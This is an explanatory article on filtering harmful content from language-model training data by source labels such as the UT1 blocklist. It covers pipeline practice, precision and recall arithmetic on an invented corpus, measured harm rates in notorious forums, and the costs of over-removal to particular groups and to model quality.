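# Inferring harm in documents from labels on their sources when filtering AI training data

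## How source labels are used to filter training data

Source-based filtering removes pornography, hate speech, fraud and similar material from AI training data by judging each document by where it came from, such as a website or forum, rather than by reading it. This takes less work than reading every document, but the source is only indirect evidence of harm because many websites mix harmful and harmless material. For example, a respectable newspaper can host a vicious comment thread, and there can be thousands of harmless pages on a site with a terrible name.

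Developers use source labels to filter training data because there is too much text for people to read. A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it pretrained its largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Most such text comes from web crawls, archives that a program builds by following links and saving the pages it reaches. The best known is Common Crawl, which anyone can download. To build the web data for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents (saved pages). A safety classifier, a model that scores how harmful a text is likely to be, can process that many documents, but someone has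 to supply the examples from which it learns, and running it over a whole crawl takes computing time.

A *source* is the website, subdomain, forum or community from which a document comes. A *source label* is a judgement attached to the whole source, such as "adult", "hateful" or "unreliable". A *flagged source* is one whose documents a developer removes, or marks as harmful, because of its label, and a *blocklist* is a list of flagged sources, usually domains or web addresses. A *document label*, by contrast, is a judgement of harm that a person or a model makes by reading one document. "Domain" means the registered name of a website, like example.org. (In some reports, among them *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the word means a subject area such as mathematics or code, which has nothing to do with addresses.)

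### From address to classifier

Many pipelines check a crawled web page's address early on. A program reduces the address to its registered domain and removes the page if that domain is on a blocklist, whatever the page contains. Some pipelines also search the address for suspicious words. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline that turns Common Crawl pages into training text, uses three word lists for this: words that count only when they stand alone between hyphens or dots, words that count anywhere in the address, and milder words that count only when two of them occur together.

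A parser then tries to extract only the main text from the saved page, leaving out menus, advertisements and buttons. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, checked addresses before this step to avoid processing pages they would discard anyway. The FLUX and Olmo 3 pipelines instead extract text first. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a German pipeline for a small model called ELMOD and list their address check after the rules for lines and whole documents.

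Simple rules check that the forum page is in the right language, is long enough and does not repeat itself too much. Word rules look for profanity. Gold and colleagues discard a text when more than 0.5% of its words appear on a list of obscene terms, a threshold they chose so that they would not lose a document over an isolated swear word. Learned classifiers usually come late because they need more computation per page. Some score quality and others score harm. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a harm filter built with 600,000 safety-scored texts and with language models as the judges.

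Only the address checks ignore what is on the page. A later rule or classifier may still catch a harmful page that a blocklist misses, but no later step restores a harmless page that a blocklist removes.

### UT1, a blocklist made for schools

The pipelines behind RefinedWeb, FLUX, ELMOD and the multilingual web corpus OSCAR all use UT1, a blocklist that was not made for AI. Fabrice Prigent maintains it at the Toulouse university formerly called Université Toulouse 1. Université Toulouse 1 (2020) offered it as a companion to squidGuard, a program that blocks web pages on an institution's network, and schools and universities use it to control internet access. Prigent's notes concede that the list may contain mistakes and ask readers to report them. A student or teacher who cannot open a page may complain, but when UT1 is used to filter a training corpus, there is no such reader to notice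 that a page is missing.

According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022), people send in addresses for the list, robots find more through known indexes, search engines and already listed sites, and Prigent publishes updates two or three times a week. In January 2020 the adult category had about 2.06 million entries. By October 2024 a public mirror of the list, Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), held 4.64 million. With that many entries, people can hardly have checked most of the sites carefully.

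Most sites in UT1 are adult sites, but the list has dozens of other categories, and many have nothing to do with harm. These categories cover 4,574 press sites, 1,896 banks, 28 cooking sites and 75 sites suitable for children under ten. UT1 also has a separate category for 20 sex education sites because filters can mistake them for pornography. A domain's presence in UT1 therefore doesn't imply that it is harmful, and what a filter removes depends on which categories the developer selects.

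Abadji and colleagues, who compiled the 22.01 release of OSCAR, used UT1's adult category to label matching documents "adult" rather than delete them, so whoever downloads the corpus can decide whether to keep them. Because UT1 contains full addresses as well as domains, the label can apply to adult pages on a social network without applying to the rest of the network. In French, 32,870 of 52,037,098 documents received the label, or about 0.06%.

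FLUX is harsher, because the second of its 13 stages rejects any document whose registered domain is in UT1, before analyzing its content. Gowtham and colleagues report that this stage removed 12,057 documents and 16.8 million tokens, or 0.26% of all tokens. But they give the input as 424.9 billion tokens, and 16.8 million is about 0.004% of that. The percentages for the other address stages fit a total of roughly 6.4 billion tokens, so perhaps these stages ran on a smaller sample, for which 0.26% is correct.

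A second discrepancy matters more because it affects which documents the filter removes. Gowtham and colleagues describe the blocked domains as adult sites in their main text, but in their appendix a match in any UT1 category leads to rejection. Taken literally, the appendix rule would also reject the newspapers and cooking sites that UT1 lists.

### What developers disclose

Large companies tend to keep their own lists. For Llama 3, Meta removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, domains ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and domains known to contain adult content. It also counted "dirty words" in the text to catch adult websites that the domain lists had missed. Meta's account of the web data doesn't include the lists, any threshold, or the share of data removed.

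The Allen Institute's address filter for Olmo 3 searches web addresses for banned words and parts of words, which it took from RefinedWeb and a later dataset, FineWeb. The Allen Institute reports that the filter removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. Like a domain blocklist, the filter excludes a whole site if a banned word is in the site's name, but it excludes only a single page if the word appears later in the address.

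Newer work still combines source checks with content checks. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model for text and images, describes filtering data against a maintained list of blocked domains before it enters the system, then scanning what remains with classifiers. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) treats domain blocklists as an efficient first safeguard, cites one list of 13 million domains, and warns that such lists may exclude a lot of data.

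It is hard to tell how common the practice is across the industry. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and sorted the harm filters into eight types. They list only Falcon, the model trained on RefinedWeb, under address blocklists. That must be an undercount, since they put Llama 3 under "safety policy" although Meta describes domain lists. They found no mention of a harm filter for another ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and they see a trend towards vaguer documentation.

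### Removing documents and training classifiers

Developers can use source labels to delete or mark documents from flagged sources, or to train a classifier. A classifier for hateful text, for example, needs thousands of hateful and harmless examples, and having people read them costs money. A developer can instead use every post from a notorious forum as a hateful example and every post from some ordinary forums as a harmless one, so that each post gets its source's label without anyone reading it.

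Quality filters often make the same kind of inference from good reputations instead of bad ones, using a text's origin in place of a judgement of its quality. For Llama 3, for example, Meta tried a lightweight classifier trained to recognise text that a Wikipedia article would cite. The FLUX pipeline reuses a classifier trained on two chosen collections, one drawn from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

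A mistaken blocklist entry affects only the documents from that source, but a classifier trained on inherited labels applies what it learned from them to documents from every source. For classifiers trained on community labels, this includes the community's habits of speech.

The usual argument for source labels is their low cost, and the Allen Institute's figures allow a rough check. Address filters went through the entire pool of Olmo 3's web data and took 1.68% of the processing time, while quality classifiers took 24.58%. If the classifiers ran only on the 39 billion or so documents that survived the other filters, as their place at the end of the pipeline suggests, they took nearly a hundred times as long per document. But the whole procedure cost about $11,300, so the classifiers' share was about $2,800, which is very little for a developer that trains large models. Heavier classifiers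 take much longer. For the same 100 billion tokens, Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes with a light classifier and 1,290 minutes with a small neural language model. Cost is therefore a good reason to avoid running a large model, but not a light classifier, over a whole crawl.

Using source labels to train a classifier also saves less labeling work than it once did, because language models can now label documents in bulk. Gold and colleagues had a language model score 1.4 million documents for educational quality, then trained their classifier on the scores.

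The better argument for blocklists may be that people can audit them when the lists are public. Anyone can look up whether a domain is in UT1, see its category and ask Prigent to correct it, whereas a classifier's score comes with no reason that a website owner could dispute. Penedo and colleagues filtered adult content by address partly for fairness, because earlier studies had found that classifiers remove too much text from minorities and that word lists remove legal and medical pages. They also inspected their blocklist and found that a few wrongly listed domains accounted for much of what it removed.

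### What a source label asserts

The accuracy of a source label depends on what it means for the source's documents, which compilers of blocklists seldom define. A label may mean only that at least one document is harmful. For example, UT1's "mixed_adult" category lists 157 websites with adult sections, and Penedo and colleagues included it in their blocklist. Taken literally, Meta's phrase about domains "known to contain adult content" also covers a site with one pornographic page out of 10,000.

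Alternatively, the label may mean that a large share of the source's documents is harmful. UT1's main adult category presumably has this meaning, since pornographic websites consist mostly of pornography, but UT1's published descriptions set no minimum share.

A label can also reflect only a publisher's bad reputation. UT1 lists 1,085 sites for fake news and 145 under "sect". These are judgements of the publisher, and a site can be given one because of a few notorious articles even if the rest of its pages are ordinary news, such as weather and football reports.

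Source labels can imply different things about a source's *harm rate*, the share of its documents that are harmful under a stated definition. A label meaning that at least one document is harmful implies only that the harm rate is above zero, and it may be barely above. A label meaning that a large share of the documents are harmful sets a higher minimum. A label that records only a source's bad reputation doesn't establish any harm rate, so someone has to read the documents to determine it.

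Two further measures describe a filter's effect on a whole corpus. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are harmful. It falls with *over-removal*, the loss of harmless documents because their source was flagged. *Recall* is the share of all harmful documents that the filter removes. It falls when there is a *coverage gap*, meaning that harmful documents stay in the data because their source was not flagged. A filter can have both low precision and low recall.

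Abadji and colleagues read the first 100 French documents marked as adult in OSCAR and found that 77 contained explicit, pornographic content. Of the other 23, two came from LGBTQI+ websites, and most of the rest came from sites that did not belong on the list. Abadji and colleagues suppose that these addresses had once belonged to adult websites and had since changed owners. The 77% precision is only a rough estimate, since the first 100 documents are not a random sample. Abadji and colleagues also found that 1,063 of the marked documents, about 3.2%, came from the website of the French LGBTQI+ magazine *Têtu*.

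Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed documents are among the 52 million unmarked ones. Abadji and colleagues had only indirect evidence. An earlier audit had found a larger proportion of adult content in a previous version of OSCAR than the blocklist found in theirs, and they took this as a sign that the list performs badly. They recommended using a model that reads the text, and the next release, announced a year later (OSCAR, 2023), included one alongside the blocklist categories.

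## Calculating document errors from harm rates and source sizes

Anyone who knew the size and harm rate of every source could calculate a blocklist's precision and recall without reading another document. Write n_s for the number of documents in source s and p_s for its harm rate, so that the source has n_s × p_s harmful documents. Then:

precision = (sum of n_s p_s over flagged sources) ÷ (sum of n_s over flagged sources)

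recall = (sum of n_s p_s over flagged sources) ÷ (sum of n_s p_s over all sources)

Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of harmful documents that the blocklist removes, and differ only in the denominator.

The formulas hold for any rule that treats all documents from a source alike, such as the domain check in FLUX. Gowtham and colleagues removed 12,057 documents with this check, and its precision is the fraction of those documents that are harmful. To estimate that fraction, someone would have to read a sample of them.

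### An invented corpus

The running example is an invented corpus of 10 million documents, in three groups of sources.

| Group of sources | Documents | Harm rate | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged forums | 100,000 | 12% | 12,000 |
| Large mixed platforms | 3,000,000 | 0.5% | 15,000 |
| Other sites | 6,900,000 | 0.02% | 1,380 |
| Whole corpus | 10,000,000 | 0.28% | 28,380 |

Suppose a developer blocks the forums. Of the 100,000 documents removed, 12,000 are harmful, so precision is 12%. Recall is 42%, because the dataset had 28,380 harmful documents in total. The developer loses 88,000 harmless documents, and 16,380 harmful ones stay in the data.

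This is a good result compared with removing a random 1% of the corpus, which would catch only 1% of the harmful documents. But more than half of the harmful documents remain, mostly on the platforms. A forum document is 24 times as likely to be harmful as a platform document, but the platforms have 30 times as many documents, so they hold more harmful ones in total. Reddit has a similar pattern. According to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), the hotspots of toxic comments tend to be small communities, yet every community with more than 100,000 comments has some toxic ones.

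### Which sources to remove first

To raise recall, the developer has to block more sources. Blocking the platforms as well raises recall to 95%, but precision falls to 0.87% and the number of harmless documents removed rises to about 3.07 million. Blocking the forums removes about 7 harmless documents for each harmful one, compared with 199 for the platforms and about 5,000 for the other sites.

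Among rules that use only the source, removing sources in order of harm rate, highest first, is expected to catch the most harmful documents for a given number removed. Suppose a rule removes 1,000 platform documents and keeps 1,000 forum documents. Removing the forum documents instead would raise the expected number of harmful documents caught from 5 to 120. A swap like this improves any rule that departs from the order of harm rates. For example, a developer who blocked only the platforms would remove 3 million documents and catch 15,000 harmful ones. Removing the forums first and then 2.9 million platform documents would catch 26,500 for the same number removed.

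This is a special case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves. Among all rules that remove at most a given share of the harmless documents, the one with the highest recall sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common an observation is among harmful documents than among harmless ones. Here the only observation is the source. The forums have 42% of the harmful documents and 0.88% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 48. The ratio is 1.8 for the platforms and 0.07 for the other sites. The ratio always rises with the harm rate, so ranking sources by either gives the same order. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* extends the result to every threshold at once, showing that no other way of scoring documents from the same information has higher recall at any given loss of harmless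 documents.

Large sources cause a problem when the developer can only remove them whole. Suppose the platforms were a single site and the developer could lose at most 3,050,000 documents. Blocking both the forums and the platform would exceed the limit, and blocking the platform alone would catch more harm than blocking the forums alone. The lemma avoids this problem by allowing a rule to remove a random part of a source. The problem mostly disappears when there are thousands of small sources.

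A developer who blocks sources in this order still has to decide where to stop. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a textbook chapter on searching document collections, derives the cut-off from how serious each of the two errors is. Applied to filtering, the rule is to block a source if p_s times the weight given to keeping a harmful document exceeds (1 − p_s) times the weight given to losing a harmless one. A developer willing to lose 100 harmless documents to remove one harmful document would therefore block the forums and keep the platforms.

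The chapter's argument for ranking by probability assumes that each document's value doesn't depend on the other documents. This may not hold in training data, where the hundredth copy of a harmful text could matter less than the first. The ranking is also the best possible only with the information it uses, so a filter that reads the text may do much better.

### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes one number in the example and leaves the other sizes and rates alone. The developer still blocks only the forums.

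| Change | Precision | Recall | Harmless documents lost | Harmful documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 42% | 88,000 | 16,380 |
| Forum harm rate doubles to 24% | 24% | 59% | 76,000 | 16,380 |
| Forums double to 200,000 documents | 12% | 59% | 176,000 | 16,380 |
| Platform harm rate doubles to 1% | 12% | 28% | 88,000 | 31,380 |
| Platforms double to 6 million documents | 12% | 28% | 88,000 | 31,380 |
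| Harm rate of other sites doubles to 0.04% | 12% | 40% | 88,000 | 17,760 |

Doubling a group's size has the same effect on recall as doubling its harm rate, because either change doubles the number of harmful documents in the group. Precision depends only on the flagged sources, so Abadji and colleagues could estimate it from marked documents alone.

Recall is also sensitive to small errors in the harm rates of large groups. If the rate for the other sites were 0.12% instead of 0.02%, they would have 8,280 harmful documents and recall would be 34%. An error of the same size in the forums' rate, 12.1% instead of 12%, would change recall by only about 0.2 percentage points. To estimate recall, a developer therefore needs very precise harm rates for large groups with few harmful documents per source, even though these sources seem least worth checking.

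The definition of harm can also change all the rates together. If a narrower definition halved every rate in the example, precision would fall to 6% while recall stayed at 42%. Two careful audits of the same blocklist can therefore produce different precision figures if they define harm differently.

### How much of the variation lies between sources

Precision and recall describe one blocklist. Knowing how well any blocklist could do on a given corpus requires a measure of how strongly harm is concentrated in particular sources.

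Give each document a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. The variance of these scores is p(1 − p), where p is the harm rate of the whole corpus. Some of that variance comes from differences between sources, and the rest from differences between documents in the same source. The *between-source share* of the variation is:

Var(p_s) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Var(p_s) is the average squared distance of the sources' harm rates from p, with each source weighted by its number of documents. In the example it is about 0.000143, and p(1 − p) is about 0.00283, so the share is about 5%. The forums contribute 96% of Var(p_s), despite having only 1% of the documents. (The calculation treats every source in a group as having the group's harm rate. If the rates differ within groups, the true share is higher.)

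Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases that cluster in places. Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues (2016), in *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, call it the intra-cluster correlation. It is essentially 0 if every village has the same rate and 1 if each village is entirely positive or entirely negative. In one of their examples, five villages have rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 75%, and the correlation is only 0.48. They also cite a survey of primary care studies in which the median was 0.01 and 90% of the values were below 0.055.

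A low between-source share limits how high precision and recall can be together. This is easiest to see with the isolation index, a closely related number that researchers use to study segregation in cities. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* describes it as the average minority proportion across areas, weighted by where members of the minority live. For a corpus, the equivalent is the harm rate of a harmful document's source, averaged over all harmful documents. In the example, 42% of harmful documents come from sources with a rate of 12%, 53% from sources with 0.5%, and the rest from sources with 0.02%, which gives an isolation index of 5.3%. The between-source share is an adjusted version of this index, and the two are nearly equal when harm is rare.

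For any source rule, precision times recall can't exceed the isolation index. The proof takes three steps:

1. Precision is the average harm rate of the flagged sources, weighted by size. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the sum of n_s p_s² over flagged sources is at least precision² times the number of removed documents.
2. Precision times the number of removed documents is the number of harmful documents removed. The sum in step 1 is therefore at least precision times that number.
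3. Divide both sides by the number of harmful documents in the corpus. The right side becomes precision times recall. The left side becomes the flagged sources' contribution to the isolation index, which can't be more than the whole index.

Blocking the forums gives a product of precision and recall of 0.051, just under the ceiling of 0.053, so no other choice of sources could do much better on this measure. On this corpus, a blocklist with 90% recall could have a precision of at most 5.9%. Precision and recall could both reach 50% only if the isolation index were at least 25%.

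Another corpus might have the same 28,380 harmful documents among 10 million, but with 26,600 of them on a few sites that have 28,000 documents in all, so that these sites are 95% harmful. Blocking them would give a precision of 95% and a recall of 94%, and would remove only 1,400 harmless documents. The between-source share is 89%. Since the overall harm rate is unchanged, the improvement comes entirely from how the harm is distributed across sources. Blocklists of dedicated pornography sites are presumably closer to this case than lists of disreputable forums.

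A source with a share of only 5% can still be informative about its documents. *An Original Stepwise Multilevel Logistic Regression Analysis of Discriminatory Accuracy* (Merlo, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) might seem to be evidence against this. The study covered 43,291 people in 218 neighbourhoods of Malmö and measured predictions by the AUC, the chance that a random person with some outcome gets a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For use of psychotropic drugs, where the neighbourhood share was 1.1%, adding a person's neighbourhood to their age, sex and income raised the AUC only from 0.616 to 0.630. For choosing a private doctor, where the share was 57.8%, the AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.895.

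Yet ranking the documents of the invented corpus by their source's harm rate gives an AUC of 0.88, even though the share is 5%. This is partly because Merlo and colleagues calculated their shares on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p)). On that scale, the step from 0.02% to 0.5% is about as large as the step from 0.5% to 12%, and a rough calculation puts the share for the invented corpus at 43%. The AUC also ignores how rare harm is, because it compares one harmful document with one harmless document, whereas the corpus has about 351 harmless documents for each harmful one. Ranking by source can therefore work well even when a blocklist of sources has poor precision.

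### Splitting sources into smaller ones

A developer can sometimes raise the between-source share by judging smaller units, such as subdomains or sections of a forum, and splitting a source never lowers it. Suppose half of the forum documents in the example come from sections where 22% are harmful, and the other half from sections where 2% are. Blocking only the worse half raises precision to 22% and reduces the number of harmless documents lost from 88,000 to 39,000, while recall falls from 42% to 39%. The between-source share rises from 5% to 8.6%. In the malaria data that Bottomley and colleagues analysed, the intra-cluster correlation was likewise higher for households (0.47) than for villages (0.28).

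Economists have tried the same approach with aid to the poor. In *Poverty alleviation through geographic targeting*, Elbers, Fujii and colleagues (2007) simulated dividing a fixed budget among areas of three countries according to how poor each area was. Targeting smaller areas such as districts or villages brought large gains, but planners could have done far better with more detailed information.

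Smaller units also take more work to judge, and most web domains are already small. *Organize the Web* (2025) counts 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents in a 200-billion-token part of Common Crawl, and 14.7 million domains with fewer. *Beyond the pale* (2026) sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open training corpus. The extremist and hateful documents it identified all came from different domains, so domain counts were of limited use for screening, though a sample of that size would rarely include two pages from the same small site anyway. If every source had only one document, the between-source share would be 100%, but labeling a source would mean reading its document.

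## Harmless documents lost when a source is blocked

Blocking a forum because of its reputation usually removes a lot of harmless text too. Researchers have read or scored posts from four notorious online communities, and in each one less than half the material was hateful or toxic by the researchers' own tests. Those tests differ too much for the figures to be ranked against each other.

### Stormfront and Gab, judged by people

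For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) hand-labelled 10,568 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They counted a sentence as hateful if it deliberately attacked a specific group of people because of that group's identity. After they dropped very short and very long sentences, 9,916 remained, of which 1,119 (11.3%) were hateful. Another 168 were hateful only in combination with neighbouring sentences, and including them raises the share to 13%.

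Later users of the data report slightly different numbers. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, report 1,427 hateful sentences out of 10,873 (13.1%) across their training and test sets. They don't explain the difference, and their total is larger than the number of sentences originally extracted, so the original count is safer to use.

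Even the original count is only a rough guide to the whole forum. De Gibert and colleagues sampled posts evenly across 22 sub-forums, so busy sub-forums counted no more than quiet ones. Hateful sentences were more common in the sub-forums on news, politics and particular countries than in those on homeschooling, social gatherings and youth. If most of Stormfront's traffic is in the political sub-forums, the forum's true rate is higher than the sample's. The annotators also had some trouble agreeing. They gave the same label about 91% of the time, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because most sentences are plainly not hateful. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

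The unit of judgement makes a larger difference. The posts averaged about two sentences, so at most about 23% of them can have contained a hateful sentence. But a web crawler saves pages, and a forum page can show a whole conversation. If each page had 20 sentences and the hateful ones were scattered at random, about 91% of pages would have at least one. Hateful sentences probably cluster in certain threads, which would lower that figure. Still, anywhere from about a tenth to most of the blocked Stormfront pages could be harmful, depending on whether a single hateful sentence makes a page harmful. The flagged forums' 12% harm rate in the running example is close to Stormfront's rate for sentences, but not necessarily to its rate for pages.

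The other 86% of sentences aren't all harmless. In one that the annotators labelled as not hateful, the writer asks where to download National Socialist speeches and music. The question attacks nobody, so it doesn't meet the definition of hateful, but a developer might well want to remove it. An invitation to a white nationalist meeting would get the same label for the same reason.

Gab is a social network popular with the far right. Kennedy and colleagues used a random sample of 27,655 Gab posts, and counted a post as hateful if it degraded a group of people or called for violence. In their training set, 2,027 of 24,353 posts (8.3%) were hateful. The share was much higher in the test set, at 372 of 1,586 (23.5%), because they selected its posts according to which group each one targeted. The test set alone therefore can't be used to estimate Gab's rate, and removing its posts left the training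 set with slightly too few hateful ones. Pooling the two sets gives 9.2%.

This figure is based on whole posts, so it is easier to apply to documents than Stormfront's. But the definition focuses on hateful argument more than bad language, so a post full of slurs and obscenity might not count. Readers also need background knowledge or reasoning across sentences to see why some posts are offensive.

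### 4chan and Voat, scored by a program

Studies of larger communities rely on automatic scores because people can't read a hundred million posts. The usual tool is Google's Perspective API, which scores a comment from 0 to 1 for how rude or disrespectful it is likely to be.

Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, scored 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They collected nearly everything posted there from June 2016 to November 2019. Of these posts, 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity and 27% for "severe toxicity", which is less sensitive to friendly swearing. The scores cover only text, but 27% of posts include an image and 2.3% have no text. The collection also lacks about 6% of threads, apparently because moderators had deleted them for breaking the rules, so some of the board's worst material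 may be missing.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites a finding that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, score at least 0.5. By this measure, toxic text is nearly nine times as common on /pol/, at 37%. But *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) found toxic scores for 18% of the samples from BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and for 11% of those from another collection called Stories. Fiction contains violence, sex and swearing, which a program built to detect rudeness will often flag. The 37% therefore probably includes some posts that a careful reader would keep.

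A study of Voat, a site similar to Reddit that attracted communities Reddit had banned, suggests that the program also misses harmful posts that are polite. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (Papasavva, Blackburn and colleagues, 2021) compared Voat's main forum for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a ring of satanic paedophiles in the American government, with four general forums on the site. Of the QAnon posts, 23.3% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 39.9% of the general posts. For severe toxicity, the shares were 13.7% and 28.2%.

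A developer who wanted to remove toxic text and could block only one of these two groups would do better to block the general forums, even though the QAnon forum has the worse reputation. But QAnon's followers have committed serious crimes, including kidnapping children to "save" them, and the movement has spread the claim that drinking chlorine dioxide prevents COVID-19. A polite post recommending chlorine dioxide could get a very low toxicity score, so the remaining 76.7% of QAnon posts are not necessarily harmless. A developer worried about misinformation would need a different test.

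Perspective also misses deliberately misspelled insults and gives unfairly high scores to posts in African American English. About 5% of the Voat posts had no text to score. Papasavva and colleagues used the scores only to compare communities, which is more reliable than taking each score at face value if errors are about equally common in each community.

### Harmless sites on a blocklist

A blocklist can also remove harmless documents because it includes a harmless site. Penedo and colleagues found this problem while building RefinedWeb's blocklist of about 4.6 million domains from selected UT1 categories. They tried the list on 832 million pages, and 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. The number of matches per listed address ranged from 1 to 79,000.

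They then inspected by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches and took several harmless ones off the list, including pop culture news sites and blogging platforms. As far as they could tell, fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but each had thousands of pages, and together they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed.

This check took little work. There were 6.04 million matches in total, so at most 1,510 addresses can have had more than 4,000 each, and the inspection covered no more than about 0.03% of the list. Anyone using a blocklist could do the same by sorting the listed domains by the number of pages each would remove and inspecting those at the top.

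Penedo and colleagues don't report how many of the 6.04 million pages came from wrongly listed domains, so the list's precision is unknown both before and after the correction. Their check would also miss harmless sites with fewer than 4,000 pages. OSCAR, for example, labelled 1,063 documents from the LGBTQI+ magazine *Têtu* as adult, well below that cut-off. Inspecting the largest sites saves the most documents for the effort, but small sites may matter more to a particular group of people.

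Developers block some harmless pages for reasons other than harm. Penedo and colleagues blocked 909 file-hosting sites and 244 chat sites because such sites tend to have spam or unstructured text. They also blocked Wikipedia, Reddit, GitHub and other common sources so that RefinedWeb would not duplicate collections that developers might add later. An audit of harm filtering should leave out pages blocked for these reasons, or it will overstate the number of mistakes.

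### Who bears the loss

There is little direct evidence on which groups lose the most from source rules, beyond single cases such as *Têtu*. These rules probably also exclude harmless health information. A 2004 white paper, *Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search*, warned that software for blocking pornography may also block legitimate health sites, especially those about sexuality. It concerns library users and other members of the public, and it doesn't distinguish blocking by address from blocking by words.

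Researchers know much more about rules that filter documents by their text rather than their source. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They found the names of real people in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. Their four groups were Western men, Western women, "post-colonial" men and "post-colonial" women. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western ones.

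Under each of the five filters aimed at harm, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The word list used for C4, a corpus of filtered web text, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A small classifier trained on toxic comments removed 0.9% and 0.3% respectively. Perspective, at the high threshold of 0.8, removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of each group's mentions. The quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, but they left most of the toxic sentences in place.

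These figures include some sentences that a developer would want to remove. For instance, the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, and many of those mentions may come from pornographic pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted everything each filter removed without checking which sentences were harmless, so their results show whose mentions were removed but not how many of the removals were mistakes.

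The researchers include address blocklists in their survey of filtering methods but didn't test any, so their percentages don't apply to source rules. Blocking a list of pornographic sites might also remove more mentions of women than of men, since it would remove pages about the same performers. It would remove fewer mentions elsewhere than a word filter would, because a domain list doesn't block a newspaper article about sexual assault for the words it contains.

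Classifiers can also mistake harmless documents for harmful ones, and can do so across the whole web. Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black", and assumed that none were hate speech apart from quotations. A classifier trained on posts from Gab wrongly flagged about 22% of them. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that word lists can remove a text that discusses a slur without using it as an insult. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies from 2021 in which removing toxic training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities.

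Source rules and text rules can therefore harm the same groups in different ways. A text rule removes some of the text about a group from every website, while a source rule removes everything from a few websites, which may include those where members of the group write for each other. Losing those sites would be hard to detect by counting mentions of the group across a corpus, because the mainstream press would still mention the group often.

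### What the model loses

People usually respond to these worries by saying that blocklists remove too little text to affect a model much. The UT1 check by Gowtham and colleagues removed 0.26% of tokens from a sample of 10,000 crawl files, and the uncorrected RefinedWeb list matched 0.73% of pages. In the running example, blocking the forums removes less than 1% of the harmless documents.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on different versions of the same data. Using a toxicity classifier to remove the most toxic 2% of C4 raised average scores on question-answering tests by 0.2%. Removing 14% lowered the scores by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered them by 2.7%. Some of that decline may simply be due to having less text.

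They also removed whole groups of sources from the Pile, an open training corpus built from many collections. This is closer to what a blocklist does, although nobody had labeled these sources harmful. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all the sources.

| Sources removed | Share of corpus | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
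| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2% | 0.0% | −1.2% |

The researchers trained one model for each removal, so differences of a few tenths of a percent may well be noise. The larger differences suggest that the kind of text matters more than the amount. Removing the academic sources took out almost twice as much text as removing the books, yet it did not measurably harm question answering. The books had more profane, toxic and sexual content than the other sources, but they also had varied and well-written text that the model evidently needed. A developer who blocked them for their toxicity scores would get a model that was less toxic but worse at answering questions.

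*Octen-WebGR* (2026) provides a more recent measurement, from search. It describes a model that answers a query with a web address it has memorised. Its developers screened the addresses against several UT1 categories and a list of malicious addresses, and also removed any web address that itself contained an email address or a login credential. This removed 2.6% of the addresses, mostly because of UT1's adult list. On a test of people looking for a particular site, the filtering would lower the share of correct first answers from 59.6% to 58.7%. Some loss was inevitable because the model can't return a page whose address was removed, and some of the missing targets were presumably pornographic sites that the developers meant to remove. Losing a page matters less in pretraining, since a model can often learn the same fact from another page.

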